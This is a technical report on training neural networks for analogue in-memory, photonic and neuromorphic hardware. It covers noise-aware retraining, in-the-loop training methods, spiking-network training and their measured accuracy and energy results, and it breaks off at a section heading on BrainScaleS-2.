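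For CIFAR-10 the team also wrote each weight to two devices on a prototype chip, using 723,444 devices without first screening out faulty ones. It then read the conductances back at intervals and ran the network in software with the measured values. Accuracy was 93.75% after 25 seconds and stayed above 92.6% for a day with one drift correction factor per layer, or above 93.5% with a fuller recalibration. Because the multiplications ran in software rather than on the crossbar, these results don't include the effects of line resistance or the noise and offsets of a full set of readout circuits. The ImageNet figure comes from simulation alone.

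ResNet-32 kept close to its ordinary accuracy with training noise of up to about 8%. The type of noise made little difference to CIFAR-10 accuracy just after programming. After some tuning, even noise added to the input images gave similar results, though weight noise preserved accuracy better over time. Accuracy was more sensitive to noise on ImageNet, where ResNet-34 lost more than half a percentage point at a noise level of just 1.2% in every layer. Keeping the first and last layers free of noise, as if a digital processor ran them, recovered more than a point.

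### Language models

Language models are harder to train this way because they are far larger and their developers have rarely published the training data, so an engineer can't simply repeat the training with noise. Büchel and colleagues instead generated 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data from each of two models, Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They then trained a copy of each model, with simulated chip errors, to match the original's probabilities for each next token, a method called distillation.

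Phi-3-mini's average score was 8 points higher when the team trained it with distillation on a billion tokens of web text than when they trained it to predict the same text. The full Phi-3-mini run took about 230 hours on 96 Nvidia V100s, an older type of GPU. It used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training, but a run of this size is still expensive for a company that wants to move an existing model to a new chip.

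The team tested the models with noise based on IBM's HERMES chip, using a formula fitted to the programming errors of all 64 cores. It repeated each test with ten random draws of the noise, each representing a new writing of the weights. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks, along with the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The retrained models also ran with 8-bit converters, a handicap the originals did not have.

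| Scores in % | Phi-3-mini: average | Phi-3-mini: GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B: average | Llama-3.2-1B: GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, chip noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Retrained, no noise | 68.4 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Retrained, chip noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |

Retraining recovers about half of the accuracy lost to noise. On average, Phi-3-mini remains 3.8 points below its original score and Llama 4.6 points below, but the loss in mathematics is larger, with Llama still 15 points down. Part of the gap comes from the loss of noise-free accuracy that the expansion predicts and from the converters. Training noise never improved the noise-free score in these experiments, unlike in some earlier work on smaller networks.

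For predictability, the spread in scores may matter more than the average score. The original Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so two chips loaded from the same file could easily differ by 10 points. After retraining, the standard deviation was 1.0 point.

Noise injection contributed less than clipping in a comparison on Phi-3-mini. Retraining with clipping alone raised the average score under chip noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise injection raised it by another 0.5. The team attributes the gain from clipping to the removal of outliers, which lets the other weights use more of the conductance range. So for these models, flat solutions explain much less of the benefit than the theory might suggest.

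The team also measured refusals, using a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of the harmful prompts. Under chip noise it refused 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points between draws, so the hardware alone could weaken a safeguard, and by a different amount on each chip. The retrained version refused 81.5% without noise and 80.7% with it. Even without noise, retraining raised Llama's refusal rate from 77% to 88.5% on harmful prompts and from 8% to 16.4% on harmless ones. A safety evaluation of the original model therefore has to be repeated on the retrained one.

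Retraining may not always be worth this trouble. The retraining-free method of Karfakis and Gupta comes close in their reproductions of the earlier simulations:

| Accuracy in % under simulated errors | Unmodified | Hardware-aware training | Karfakis and Gupta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, phase-change | 61.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50, RRAM | 58.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, phase-change | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
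| Llama-3.2-1B, phase-change | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

Their method leaves the function the network computes unchanged in exact arithmetic, so a safety test of the original network still describes what the chip is supposed to do. Retraining seems to keep a real advantage mainly for small language models, where a few points can be a large share of the drop caused by noise.

### Training only a small added part

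Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to retrain. It leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

y = Wx + c·BAx,

where c is a fixed scale. A has r rows and B has r columns. With r = 8, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of 4.2 million weights needs only about 33,000 new ones. On an analogue chip, W can stay in its devices while A and B adapt the network both to a new task and to the chip's errors.

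*Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters* describes a version that keeps the small matrices on digital processors rather than the analogue arrays. Changing the task then means loading a small digital file, without rewriting any devices. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the small matrices on simulated analogue arrays as well. This removes the separate digital path but exposes the trainable weights to the same errors. The backward pass becomes noisy, and the weights can change only in fixed-size steps.

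The October 2026 paper tests this on question answering, with 7-bit input converters and 2% random noise on the inputs. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| F1 in %, trained with the optimiser Muon | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect inputs | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| Noisy inputs | 24.5 | 19.2 |
| Noisy inputs, reshaped | 43.6 | 25.2 |

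Reshaping shrinks the input channels that are regularly large and enlarges the matching weights in W to compensate. For the small matrices, it also sends the eight most extreme channels along a protected path with perfect converters. No real chip has such converters, but the results depend little on this assumption, since shrinking the large channels alone brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 42.0.

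LoRA alone did not make up for the noisy inputs, even though the noise was present throughout training. Li and colleagues also needed a digital memory to accumulate changes too small for a single conductance step. Without it, the smaller Llama gave no exactly right answers. For the larger model, only the attention matrices of the first six blocks were analogue, so 43.6 is not the score of a fully analogue model. The whole study is a simulation, and tests on physical devices are left to future work.

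### When the simulation has the wrong errors

None of these language models ran on an analogue chip. Büchel and colleagues reported in 2025 that chip experiments with hardware-aware training had covered only networks of fewer than 50 million parameters. Results for larger networks assume that the simulated errors resemble the real ones. If they do not, training produces a network that is robust to the simulated errors but not necessarily to the chip's.

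The expansion shows that errors shared across weights can raise the loss far more than independent ones. If the errors are independent with mean zero, only the diagonal entries H_ii of H contribute to the average loss, so training with them does not directly penalise the rest of H. If all the weights shift together by an amount s, the slope terms no longer cancel and every entry of H contributes. In the extreme case where all entries of H equal h, independent errors of size s in 1,000 weights add ½ × 1,000 × s²h to the average loss, while a common shift of the same size adds ½ × 1,000,000 × s²h through the curvature, a thousand times as much.

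Drift is a shift of this kind. In the 2020 IBM study, a CIFAR-10 network trained to tolerate random errors of 3.8% fell to 10% accuracy, equivalent to guessing among ten classes, within about 1,000 seconds when the team did not correct for drift. At the devices' average drift coefficient of 0.06, the weights had shrunk by only about 20% since the first reading. A test at 25 seconds would have given 93.75% accuracy and missed the problem.

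Methods that protect a model against rounding can also fail to protect it against noise. Büchel and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini after preparing it with SpinQuant, a method for 4-bit digital weights. The model averaged 67.6% with rounding alone but 43.7% when chip noise was added, well below the unmodified model's 62.0%. A model trained with simulated rounding did better but still lost 5.1 points to chip noise, compared with 2.2 for the model trained with random errors. The team attributes this to rounding always producing the same error for the same weight, which lets training adapt to those particular errors without making the model tolerant of others.

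Training with random noise also helps against some other errors. The retrained Phi-3-mini beat the model trained with rounding by 20.6 points at double the chip noise, and by 7 points under noise measured on RRAM devices. It also did better under simulated read noise and drift. However, these results only compare it with a weaker model, so its own scores could still be poor.

Simulating the chip's errors more faithfully may help. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) fits its error model to measurements from hundreds of chips and checks it against chip measurements held back from the fitting. The KL divergence between the modelled and measured error distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was only 0.003. This is much better evidence than an assumed bell curve. But a close match in how often each size of error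 occurs would not reveal whether the errors on one chip tend to go in the same direction, which the expansion shows could be a problem.

Noise levels also change during use, for instance with temperature. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) extends noisy training to cover such changes, after observations on real analogue hardware. It is unclear which distortions training can compensate for. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) argues that most methods give little insight into this because they target specific hardware effects with rule-of-thumb error models.

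An engineer can look for the problem by running the same weights in exact arithmetic, in the simulator and on the chip. The drop in accuracy from exact arithmetic to the simulator comes from the errors being simulated. Any further drop on the chip comes from errors that the simulator lacks. Repeating the comparison after a day or at another temperature can expose errors that were absent at first. The 2020 team could train with a single noise figure, but it needed a far more detailed model to reproduce how accuracy changed over the day. In that model, drift and read noise depended on each device's conductance and on time. A noise model that is good enough for training may therefore be much too crude to support a claim about how the chip will perform next month.

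## Training with the physical system in the loop

Training in software depends on a good simulator, and engineers can usually build one for a crossbar. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a software-trained classifier of handwritten digits fell only from 96.4% to 94.0% when it was moved onto a chip with resistive crossbars. Many optical and mechanical systems are much harder to simulate. Light may scatter off flaws that nobody has mapped, and a small misalignment in an early layer changes the input to every later one.

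*Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) credits physics-aware training to Logan Wright's team, which ran into this problem with laser pulses. The team sent shaped pulses through a crystal that turns infrared light blue, and used the blue spectrum to tell seven spoken vowels apart. Its digital model typically predicted each output value to within 1–2% and also imitated the noise, but a network trained entirely on that model recognised at most about 40% of the vowels on the real equipment. The alternative is to include the equipment in the training loop.

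### The missing derivative

Backpropagation requires knowing how much each layer's output would change if one of its inputs or settings changed slightly. In software this is easy, because the program can differentiate the layer's formula. A physical system only turns an input x and settings θ into an output y. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical computing, notes that atoms don't store gradients. In an optical system, for example, a camera records where the light went, but not where it would have gone at a slightly different setting.

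Crossbars are a partial exception, since they can run their multiplication backwards. For other systems, engineers could measure each derivative by changing one setting at a time, but a device with 10,000 settings would need 10,000 extra measurements for every update.

### Physics-aware training

Each update in physics-aware training has four steps:

1. Send a training example and the current settings into the physical system, and record the output of every layer.
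2. Compare the final output with the right answer. The resulting error is the device's real error, apart from measurement noise.
3. Work back from the last layer to the first, multiplying the error by the digital model's derivatives. Calculate those derivatives at the inputs measured in step 1, not at simulated ones.
4. Move each setting a small step against its estimated slope.

A small example shows why errors build up less with the physical system in the loop than when training in simulation. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through three layers, each of which should multiply it by its own adjustable setting θ. The correct output is 1. The real layers multiply by 1.1θ, a 10% error that the digital model lacks. Training in simulation leaves all three settings at 1, because the model's output is already correct. The real output is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331, an error of about 33%.

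Physics-aware training starts from the measured outputs of the three layers, which are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331. The final error is 0.331. For the last setting, the estimated slope is this error times the layer's measured input, or 0.331 × 1.21 = 0.40, while the true slope is 0.44. For the first setting, the estimate is 0.33 and the true slope is also 0.44. All the estimates are too small, but they have the right sign, so one update with a step size of 0.1 brings the real output down to 1.19. Further updates bring it to 1, so the model's errors slow the training but don't change the final output.

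This works only if the estimated gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the true one. An interferometer, which splits light into two paths and recombines it, can easily violate that condition. Suppose the model predicts an output of ½(1 + cos θ), but an unknown offset between the paths makes the real output ½(1 − cos θ). At θ = 1 the measured output is 0.23. If the target is 0.5, training should raise the output, so it lowers θ, as the model prescribes. This lowers the real output instead, and training continues in the wrong direction until θ and the output are both 0.

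In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated a 64 × 64 mesh of interferometers with random manufacturing errors. Training on an error-free model gave 69.1% accuracy on handwritten digits. Physics-aware training, which used the same model for its backward pass, did no better, at 67.7%. Dual adaptive training, a variant that also learns corrections to the model, reached 92.3% but took more than three times as long.

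Wright's team used physics-aware training to classify handwritten digits with three physical systems:

- a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker: 87%
- an analogue circuit built around one transistor: 93%
- the laser and crystal, combined with trainable digital layers: 97%

These are modest results, since a simple linear classifier on a computer gets about 90%. The plate did contribute something, because accuracy fell to chance when the team left its vibrations out of the calculation. The optical system's digital layers reached roughly 90% without the crystal.

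A more recent optical experiment directly compared physics-aware training with training in simulation. In *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026) projected a pattern of light onto a chip to control how the chip bends a laser beam in about 10,000 places. They trained the pattern to send each of four beams to its own exit. With a digital model slightly less accurate than their best one, training in simulation left unwanted light at about −15 decibels, or 3% of the target power. Physics-aware training reduced it to about −20 decibels, or 1%.

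Collecting the 500,000 measurements for the digital model took 43 hours. The team could then train each new task in 10 to 20 minutes. Every training update also runs the digital model, so physics-aware training saves energy only when the device is in use after training.

### Changing the parameters and measuring the loss

The simplest way to do without a backward model is to change the parameters and see whether the loss goes up or down. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all of them at once. Each parameter i gets a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, and the engineer measures the loss L with every parameter moved by a small amount δ in the direction of its sign, then in the opposite direction. The estimated slope and the update are

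G_i = s_i · [L(θ + δs) − L(θ − δs)] / 2δ, and θ_i → θ_i − μG_i.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) requires measuring only the loss. *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) reports that, for a photonic chip with 64 parameters, SPSA needed two measurements per update, compared with at least 128 for changing the parameters one at a time.

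The estimates are very rough. In the small crossbar from the start of this report, the true slopes for the four weights are −0.04, −0.06, −0.03 and −0.045. If δ is 0.01 and the random signs are +, −, + and +, the two measured losses differ by 0.0011, which gives an estimate of −0.055 for three of the weights and +0.055 for the second. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the four changes together still lower the loss. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, prove that for small changes the average of such estimates over many random draws equals the true gradient.

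Hardware noise can hide the difference in loss that SPSA has to detect. A typical read error of 5.4% in the crossbar's 12 µS device changes the loss by about 0.004, more than three times that difference. Slow noise matters little because it is almost the same in both measurements, but with fast noise the engineer has to make larger changes or repeat the measurements.

*Multiplexed gradient descent* (McCaughan, Oripov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that suits analogue circuits. Each parameter oscillates slightly at its own frequency, and the hardware broadcasts the resulting changes in the loss to all of them. A circuit at each parameter multiplies this signal by the parameter's own oscillation and averages the product over time, which filters out the effects of the other parameters. Each parameter can then be updated without information about the rest of the network.

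Researchers disagree about how well these methods scale. Momeni and colleagues list SPSA's training time as proportional to the number of parameters, which would rule it out for large networks. Oripov and colleagues simulated networks of different sizes, the largest with more than a million parameters, learning to classify small pictures of clothing. The time needed to get an accurate gradient grew in proportion to network size, but the time to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold across a more than thousandfold range of sizes. Training does not need an accurate gradient at every step. These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy, and the analogue chips that used such methods in the 1990s had only about ten weights.

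*Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) reports 92.71% accuracy on handwritten digits with SPSA. A related method called PEPG, which tries random settings and shifts towards those that do well, reached 95.39%. The same equipment reached 89.43% when used as a purely linear system. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports a similar figure of 94.49%, but this is weaker evidence because the "hardware" that SPSA fine-tuned was a simulation of a chip that nobody had yet made.

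### Sending the error back through random weights

Direct feedback alignment doesn't need the forward weights to send errors back. It sends the final error e straight to each layer through a fixed matrix of random numbers, B. The layer's weights W then change by

ΔW = −μ · [(B·e) ⊙ σ′(a)] · xᵀ,

where x is the layer's input, a is its list of weighted sums, σ′ is the slope of its non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Random feedback can work because the forward weights adapt during training until the random signal becomes a useful guide.

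The engineer has to measure x, a and the final error, and know σ′ or a similar function. This limits the method to hardware whose linear and non-linear parts can be separated. In the largest use that Momeni and colleagues describe, an optical device performed the random multiplication, but the networks it trained were digital. They consider fully physical versions scarce, and report that accuracy suffers most in convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and in recurrent networks, which process sequences.

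Satoshi Sunada's team at Kanazawa University has extended the method to systems whose signals vary continuously in time. *Improved Training for Energy-Saving Neural Nets* (Ehrenstein, 2025) reports that an optoelectronic circuit trained this way performed as well as conventional networks in the team's tests.

### A separate goal for each layer

Local learning avoids sending errors between layers by giving each layer its own loss. In the forward-forward algorithm, the network processes a "positive" example, such as an image with its correct label, and a "negative" one, such as the same image with a wrong label. Training adjusts each layer's weights so that the layer responds strongly to the positive example and weakly to the negative one. A common measure of the response is the sum of the layer's squared outputs.

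Physical local learning compares the two responses directly. If a layer produces the list of outputs y₊ for the positive example and y₋ for the negative one, their cosine similarity is

S = (y₊ · y₋) / (|y₊| |y₋|).

S is the cosine similarity between a layer's outputs for two examples, and it equals 1 when the two lists of outputs have the same direction. The layer's weights are adjusted by gradient descent on a loss that rises with S, so the two outputs become easier to tell apart. The engineer has to measure every layer's output for both examples. *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks*, by Momeni and colleagues, describes vowel and image classification with acoustic, microwave and optical wave systems.

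The method doesn't need a detailed model of the non-linear physics, but Momeni and colleagues point out that calculating the slope still takes some knowledge of each layer. They also consider it far from clear that local learning can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations. Wang and colleagues add that the paired examples make the method slow and increase the data and memory it needs.

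Their own method needs no negative examples. Each layer learns to keep information about the right answer and discard other information about the input. The team trains the first layer in software, writes its weights to the chip and measures the chip's outputs. Those outputs, errors included, become the training inputs for the next layer. On crossbars with 1,024 × 128 devices, the resulting network classified 96.3% of handwritten digits correctly, 2.3 points more than the software-trained one. A digital computer still calculates the gradient within each layer.

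In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) combine local objectives with small parameter changes to obtain gradients from forward runs alone. They demonstrate the method on a simulated photonic network.

### Letting the system settle twice

Equilibrium propagation suits systems that naturally settle into a state of minimum energy, such as a network of resistors. The engineer applies the input, lets the system settle and measures its state, s₀. A weak force of strength β then pulls the output towards the right answer, and the system settles into a slightly different state, s_β. If E is the energy, each parameter changes by

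Δθ = −(μ/β) · [∂E/∂θ at s_β − ∂E/∂θ at s₀].

For a resistor with conductance g and voltage V across it, ∂E/∂g is ½V², so the update for each resistor depends only on its own voltage in the two states.

For example, suppose two resistors of conductance 1 are in series between 1 volt and 0 volts, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. The output is 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.6. Pulling the output towards the target with β = 0.1 raises it to 0.505 volts. The voltage across the upper resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.495, so with μ = 1 the rule raises that resistor's conductance by 0.024. It lowers the lower resistor's conductance by the same amount. Both changes raise the output, and both are close to the exact gradient step of 0.025. A smaller β would bring them closer to that step but make the voltage difference harder to measure.

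Momeni and colleagues report that a D-Wave machine, which searches for low-energy states, matched software accuracy on handwritten digits with a version of this method. In simulation, researchers have used the method to train networks on a reduced-resolution version of the ImageNet photographs. Comparing the two states is the hard part. The D-Wave experiment stored them in external memory, which uses some of the energy that the method should save. Other prototypes run two copies of the network side by side, and any mismatch between them would distort the update.

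Some other systems can measure their own gradients. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) works out the conditions under which a second experiment on the same system gives the exact gradient, without a digital model. But many methods of this kind assume ideal physics, such as light passing through the device without loss, and real devices only approximate it.

### Choosing between the methods

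The training times below follow the comparison by Momeni and colleagues. T is the time that ordinary backpropagation would take, and N is the number of parameters.

| Method | What to measure | Digital model | Training time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-aware training | Every layer's output | Yes | About T | A poor model can give a wrong gradient |
| SPSA | The loss, twice per update | No | About N × T (disputed) | Noisy estimates |
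| Direct feedback alignment | Layer inputs and sums, final error | Only of the non-linear function | More than T | Less accurate |
| Physical local learning | Layer outputs for paired examples | No | More than T | Unproven at scale |
| Equilibrium propagation | Two settled states | No | Constant, in theory | Only for systems that minimise energy |

The published review by Momeni and colleagues concludes that no method has yet trained large physical models as well as backpropagation trains digital ones. The preprint adds that an ideal method would need no model of the hardware, save time and energy, and cope with drift, noise and differences between copies of a device. No known method fully achieves any of these aims.

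Physics-aware training has the best record so far for devices with a reasonable digital model. SPSA is easier to set up and makes sense when there are few parameters or when the hardware can run millions of trials per second. Researchers have also trained spiking hardware in the loop, including the small optical chip in *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025).

### One set of parameters for one device

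Training in the loop adapts the parameters to the faults of the particular device used. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the network that dual adaptive training had brought to 92.3% accuracy fell to as little as 58.6% when they moved its parameters to other meshes of the same design. The curvature of its loss was also almost twice that of the network trained wholly in software, so small changes in the parameters did more harm.

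Wright's team argued that physics-aware training should make a network robust to differences between devices, because random errors average out during training. This is plausible for noise that changes at every measurement, but a manufacturing error stays the same throughout training on one device, so the network can learn to depend on it.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is sharpness-aware training, which aims for flat solutions without the random noise used in hardware-aware training. Each step first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. Combined with physics-aware training, this gave 96.1% on the simulated mesh used for training and 95.2% on the others.

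Sharpness-aware training in software alone reached 94.1%, more than either in-the-loop method reached without sharpness-aware training. So for hardware with even a rough simulator, a robust software-trained network may be a better choice than one fitted to a single device. However, the simulated errors were centred on the ideal design, which favours training on that design. A fault shared by a whole production batch would be a harder test of software-only training.

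The team also tested a real optical chip, using four of its microrings. Microrings are tiny loops of silicon that control how much light passes. The team trained both networks in software on a model that treated all the rings as identical, and measured the rings for this model with the chip at 22 °C.

| Accuracy on handwritten digits | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
| --- | --- | --- |
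| Chip held at 22 °C | 80% | 97% |
| Chip at a room temperature of 20 °C, without temperature control | 52% | 91% |

In-the-loop training at a single temperature might not prevent such a loss, because the network would have been trained only on the chip's behaviour at that temperature. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their trained patterns performed about equally well throughout two weeks of testing. However, they advise leaving the chip in the dark or in uniform light when it is idle, because long exposure to a fixed pattern had left traces that lasted for hours.

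Repairs raise the same problem. In a free-space optical system, Xu and colleagues rotated one component by 1 degree relative to another, and the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 98% to 43%. A technician could do the same damage by removing a part and putting the original back slightly crooked. During Wang and colleagues' experiments, one of the chip's converters broke, and accuracy on handwritten digits dropped to 73.5%. Retraining the later layers on the faulty signals brought accuracy back above 90%. But the retrained system had new weights and might fail on different inputs than before, so earlier test results no longer applied to it.

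A garage that replaces such a chip in a car would therefore have to train and test the new one, or rely on evidence that the old settings work across the full range of manufactured chips. If the original chip is destroyed, a copy of its settings may not be enough to restore what it had learned, which Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. The work also grows with the number of devices. If each one needed 43 hours of measurements, as Zhao and colleagues' chip did, a single test bench would take almost five years to prepare 1,000 of them.

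## Training spiking networks for neuromorphic chips

At any moment, a unit in a spiking network either sends a spike or does not. Backpropagation needs outputs that change smoothly with the weights, so it can't train a spiking network directly, even on a noise-free digital chip. Engineers have several workarounds, which have different hardware requirements.

### From input to spike

The standard spiking unit is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It has a voltage V, the membrane potential, which input spikes push up or down and which otherwise leaks back to a resting value:

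C·dV/dt = −g(V − V_rest) + I.

C is the unit's capacitance, g its leak conductance and I the input current. When V reaches a threshold θ, the unit sends a spike and resets V. The analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 stores V as a real voltage on a capacitor. A digital chip calculates it in steps:

V[t] = γ·V[t−1] + Σ_i w_i x_i[t],

where γ is the fraction of V that survives each step, w_i is the weight of input i, and x_i[t] is 1 if that input spikes at step t and 0 otherwise.

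A unit might have γ = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and two inputs, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.55.

| Step | Input spike | V | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.600 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.480 | none |
| 3 | B | 0.384 + 0.55 = 0.934 | none |
| 4 | A | 0.747 + 0.6 = 1.347 | spike, then V = 0 |

Suppose the unit should have fired at step 3. Raising B's weight from 0.55 to 0.56 raises V to 0.944, which is still too low to change the output or the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero. The output jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the threshold, where the slope is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path from the loss back to a weight, so a single zero makes the whole path's gradient zero.

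### Converting an ordinary network

The simplest solution is to train an ordinary network and then replace its units with spiking ones, whose firing rates represent the original units' outputs. Suppose a spiking unit has no leak and subtracts 1 from V whenever it fires. With a constant input of 0.37, it fires 3 times in 10 steps, a rate of 0.30, and 37 times in 100 steps, a rate of 0.37. A more exact answer therefore takes more time and more spikes.

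*Ultra-Low-Energy Open-Circuit Fault Diagnosis for Three-Phase Inverters* (2026) shows this trade-off in a converted network that detects faults in power electronics. Higher firing rates improved accuracy until it matched the original network's, after which they only increased energy use. The energy figures are estimates for Intel's Loihi chip.

Small conversion errors can build up when a network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes a converted robot controller that used 12.3% of the energy a GPU needed for the network's operations. The robot started on a good path to its goal, but errors from spike encoding and rounding probably accumulated on the way. This accumulation could easily go unnoticed if the controller were tested only on single decisions.

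Conversion needs a chip that can run the finished network and whose units behave as the software assumes, which analogue units don't quite do. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports that a network converted for the first BrainScaleS system needed several tens of further rounds of training on the hardware to approach its software accuracy.

### Surrogate gradients

Surrogate-gradient training keeps the real, all-or-nothing spike in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces the spike's slope with a smooth function that is largest near the threshold. A common choice is

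ψ(V) = 1/(1 + β|V − θ|)²,

where β sets how quickly the slope falls away. With β = 10, the slope is 0.36 at step 3 of the example, where V is 0.934, but only 0.03 at step 2. If the loss at step 3 is ½(S − 1)², where S is 1 for a spike and 0 for none, its estimated slope for B's weight is −0.36. A step size of 0.2 raises that weight to 0.62. This brings V just above 1, and the unit fires.

A's first spike also contributed to V at step 3, because 64% of its effect remained. The training program accounts for such delayed effects by recording every unit's potential at every time step and working backwards through the recording. This method, called backpropagation through time, needs more memory for longer inputs. It normally runs on a GPU, so the chip only has to match the software model or, if it is analogue, make its potentials readable by the computer.

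The program can also simulate the chip's rounding. *LOKI* (2025) reports that a low-precision digital design trained this way reached 98.0% accuracy on a spiking version of the handwritten digits, using an estimated 120 nanojoules per digit. Both figures come from simulated hardware. Spiking networks can still be slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. *EdgeSpike* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 91.4% on five sensing tasks, compared with 92.6% for conventional networks with 8-bit numbers.

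### Local rules and broadcast errors

Few neuromorphic chips could run backpropagation through time themselves, because they would have to store the network's activity at every time step and send errors back through every layer. Local learning rules instead change each weight using only information available at that connection.

The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). It strengthens a connection whose input spike comes shortly before the output spike, and weakens one whose input spike comes shortly after:

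- Δw = +a·exp(−Δt/τ) if the input comes first
- Δw = −a·exp(−Δt/τ) if the output comes first

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, a is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If a is 0.1 and τ is two steps, B's weight in the example grows by 0.06, because its spike comes one step before the output. An input spike two steps after the output would reduce its weight by 0.04. The chip only needs to store recent spikes at each connection. However, the rule doesn't use any information about whether the output was right, so it can pick out patterns in the inputs but can't learn a labelled task on its own.

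Three-factor rules add a signal that the chip broadcasts to many connections, such as a reward or an error. The rule e-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues published in 2020, uses this to approximate backpropagation through time. Each connection keeps a trace e_i[t] = γ·e_i[t−1] + x_i[t], which fades at the same rate as the potential. The weight then changes by

Δw_i = −μ Σ_t E[t]·ψ(V[t])·e_i[t],

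where μ is the step size and E[t] is the error signal for the unit, a weighted sum of the errors at the network's outputs. At step 3 the traces of A and B are 0.64 and 1. If E is −1 at that step and μ is 0.2, the two weights grow by 0.05 and 0.07, just as they would with a surrogate gradient and backpropagation through time. In a larger network, e-prop leaves out the effects that a unit's spike has on later errors through other units, so its gradient is only approximate. The hardware needs memory for each trace, access to V during learning and a route for the error signal.

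### Learning on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 cores and can hold up to a million neurons. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the chip to recognise 40 classes of objects in videos from OpenLORIS, a robotics dataset. A fixed conventional network first converted each video frame into 1,280 numbers.

Each neuron on the chip stores one example, called a prototype, in its weights w. For an input x, the neuron's potential starts at the similarity y = w·x and rises by a fixed amount b at every step. The neuron fires when its potential reaches the threshold θ, which takes (θ − y)/b steps, rounded up. With θ = 1 and b = 0.05, a similarity of 0.90 leads to a spike after 2 steps and a similarity of 0.70 after 6. The first neuron to fire gives the answer and silences the rest. Similarities of 0.88 and 0.86 both lead to a spike after 3 steps,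 and the team attributes part of the network's lost accuracy to this coarse timing.

The team designed a three-factor rule that moves the winning prototype towards the input after a right answer and away from it after a wrong one:

Δw = α(r·x − |r|·y·w),

where α is the learning rate and r is +1 or −1. The second term keeps the length of w close to 1 without any global calculation. The version on the chip is simpler. It never adjusts a prototype after storing it, and adds a new one when no neuron recognises the input or the answer is wrong. It therefore needs about twice as many prototypes, and the experiment is weaker evidence for gradual learning on the chip than the full rule would suggest.

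After training on 25 videos of each object, the spiking method on Loihi 2 reached 90.0% accuracy. Replay, a method that rehearses stored examples, reached 90.8% on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and the most accurate method reached 96.2%. Loihi 2 needed 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules to make a prediction and learn from it, while Replay on the Jetson's GPU used 341 times as much energy. Some of this gap comes from the algorithm, since the non-spiking version of the Loihi 2 method, run on the Jetson's CPU, used 70 times as much energy as Loihi 2.

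These figures also exclude the conventional network that processes the frames. Even with 8-bit numbers, it uses 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, not counting idle power. Replay's learning step accounts for 32% of the combined energy on that measure, so moving only the learning to Loihi 2 would save at most about a third.

Loihi 2 uses whole-number weights, and all its cores finish one time step before any of them starts the next. The same weights, inputs and starting state should therefore produce the same spikes on every run and every working chip, unless the program adds randomness. SpiNNaker2 runs its neurons as software on 152 processor cores, and repeating a run exactly also requires controlling when messages arrive. If a chip keeps learning in use, its results depend on every input it has received so far. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026)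 gives this as one reason such systems are hard to freeze and inspect.

### Training on BrainScaleS-2

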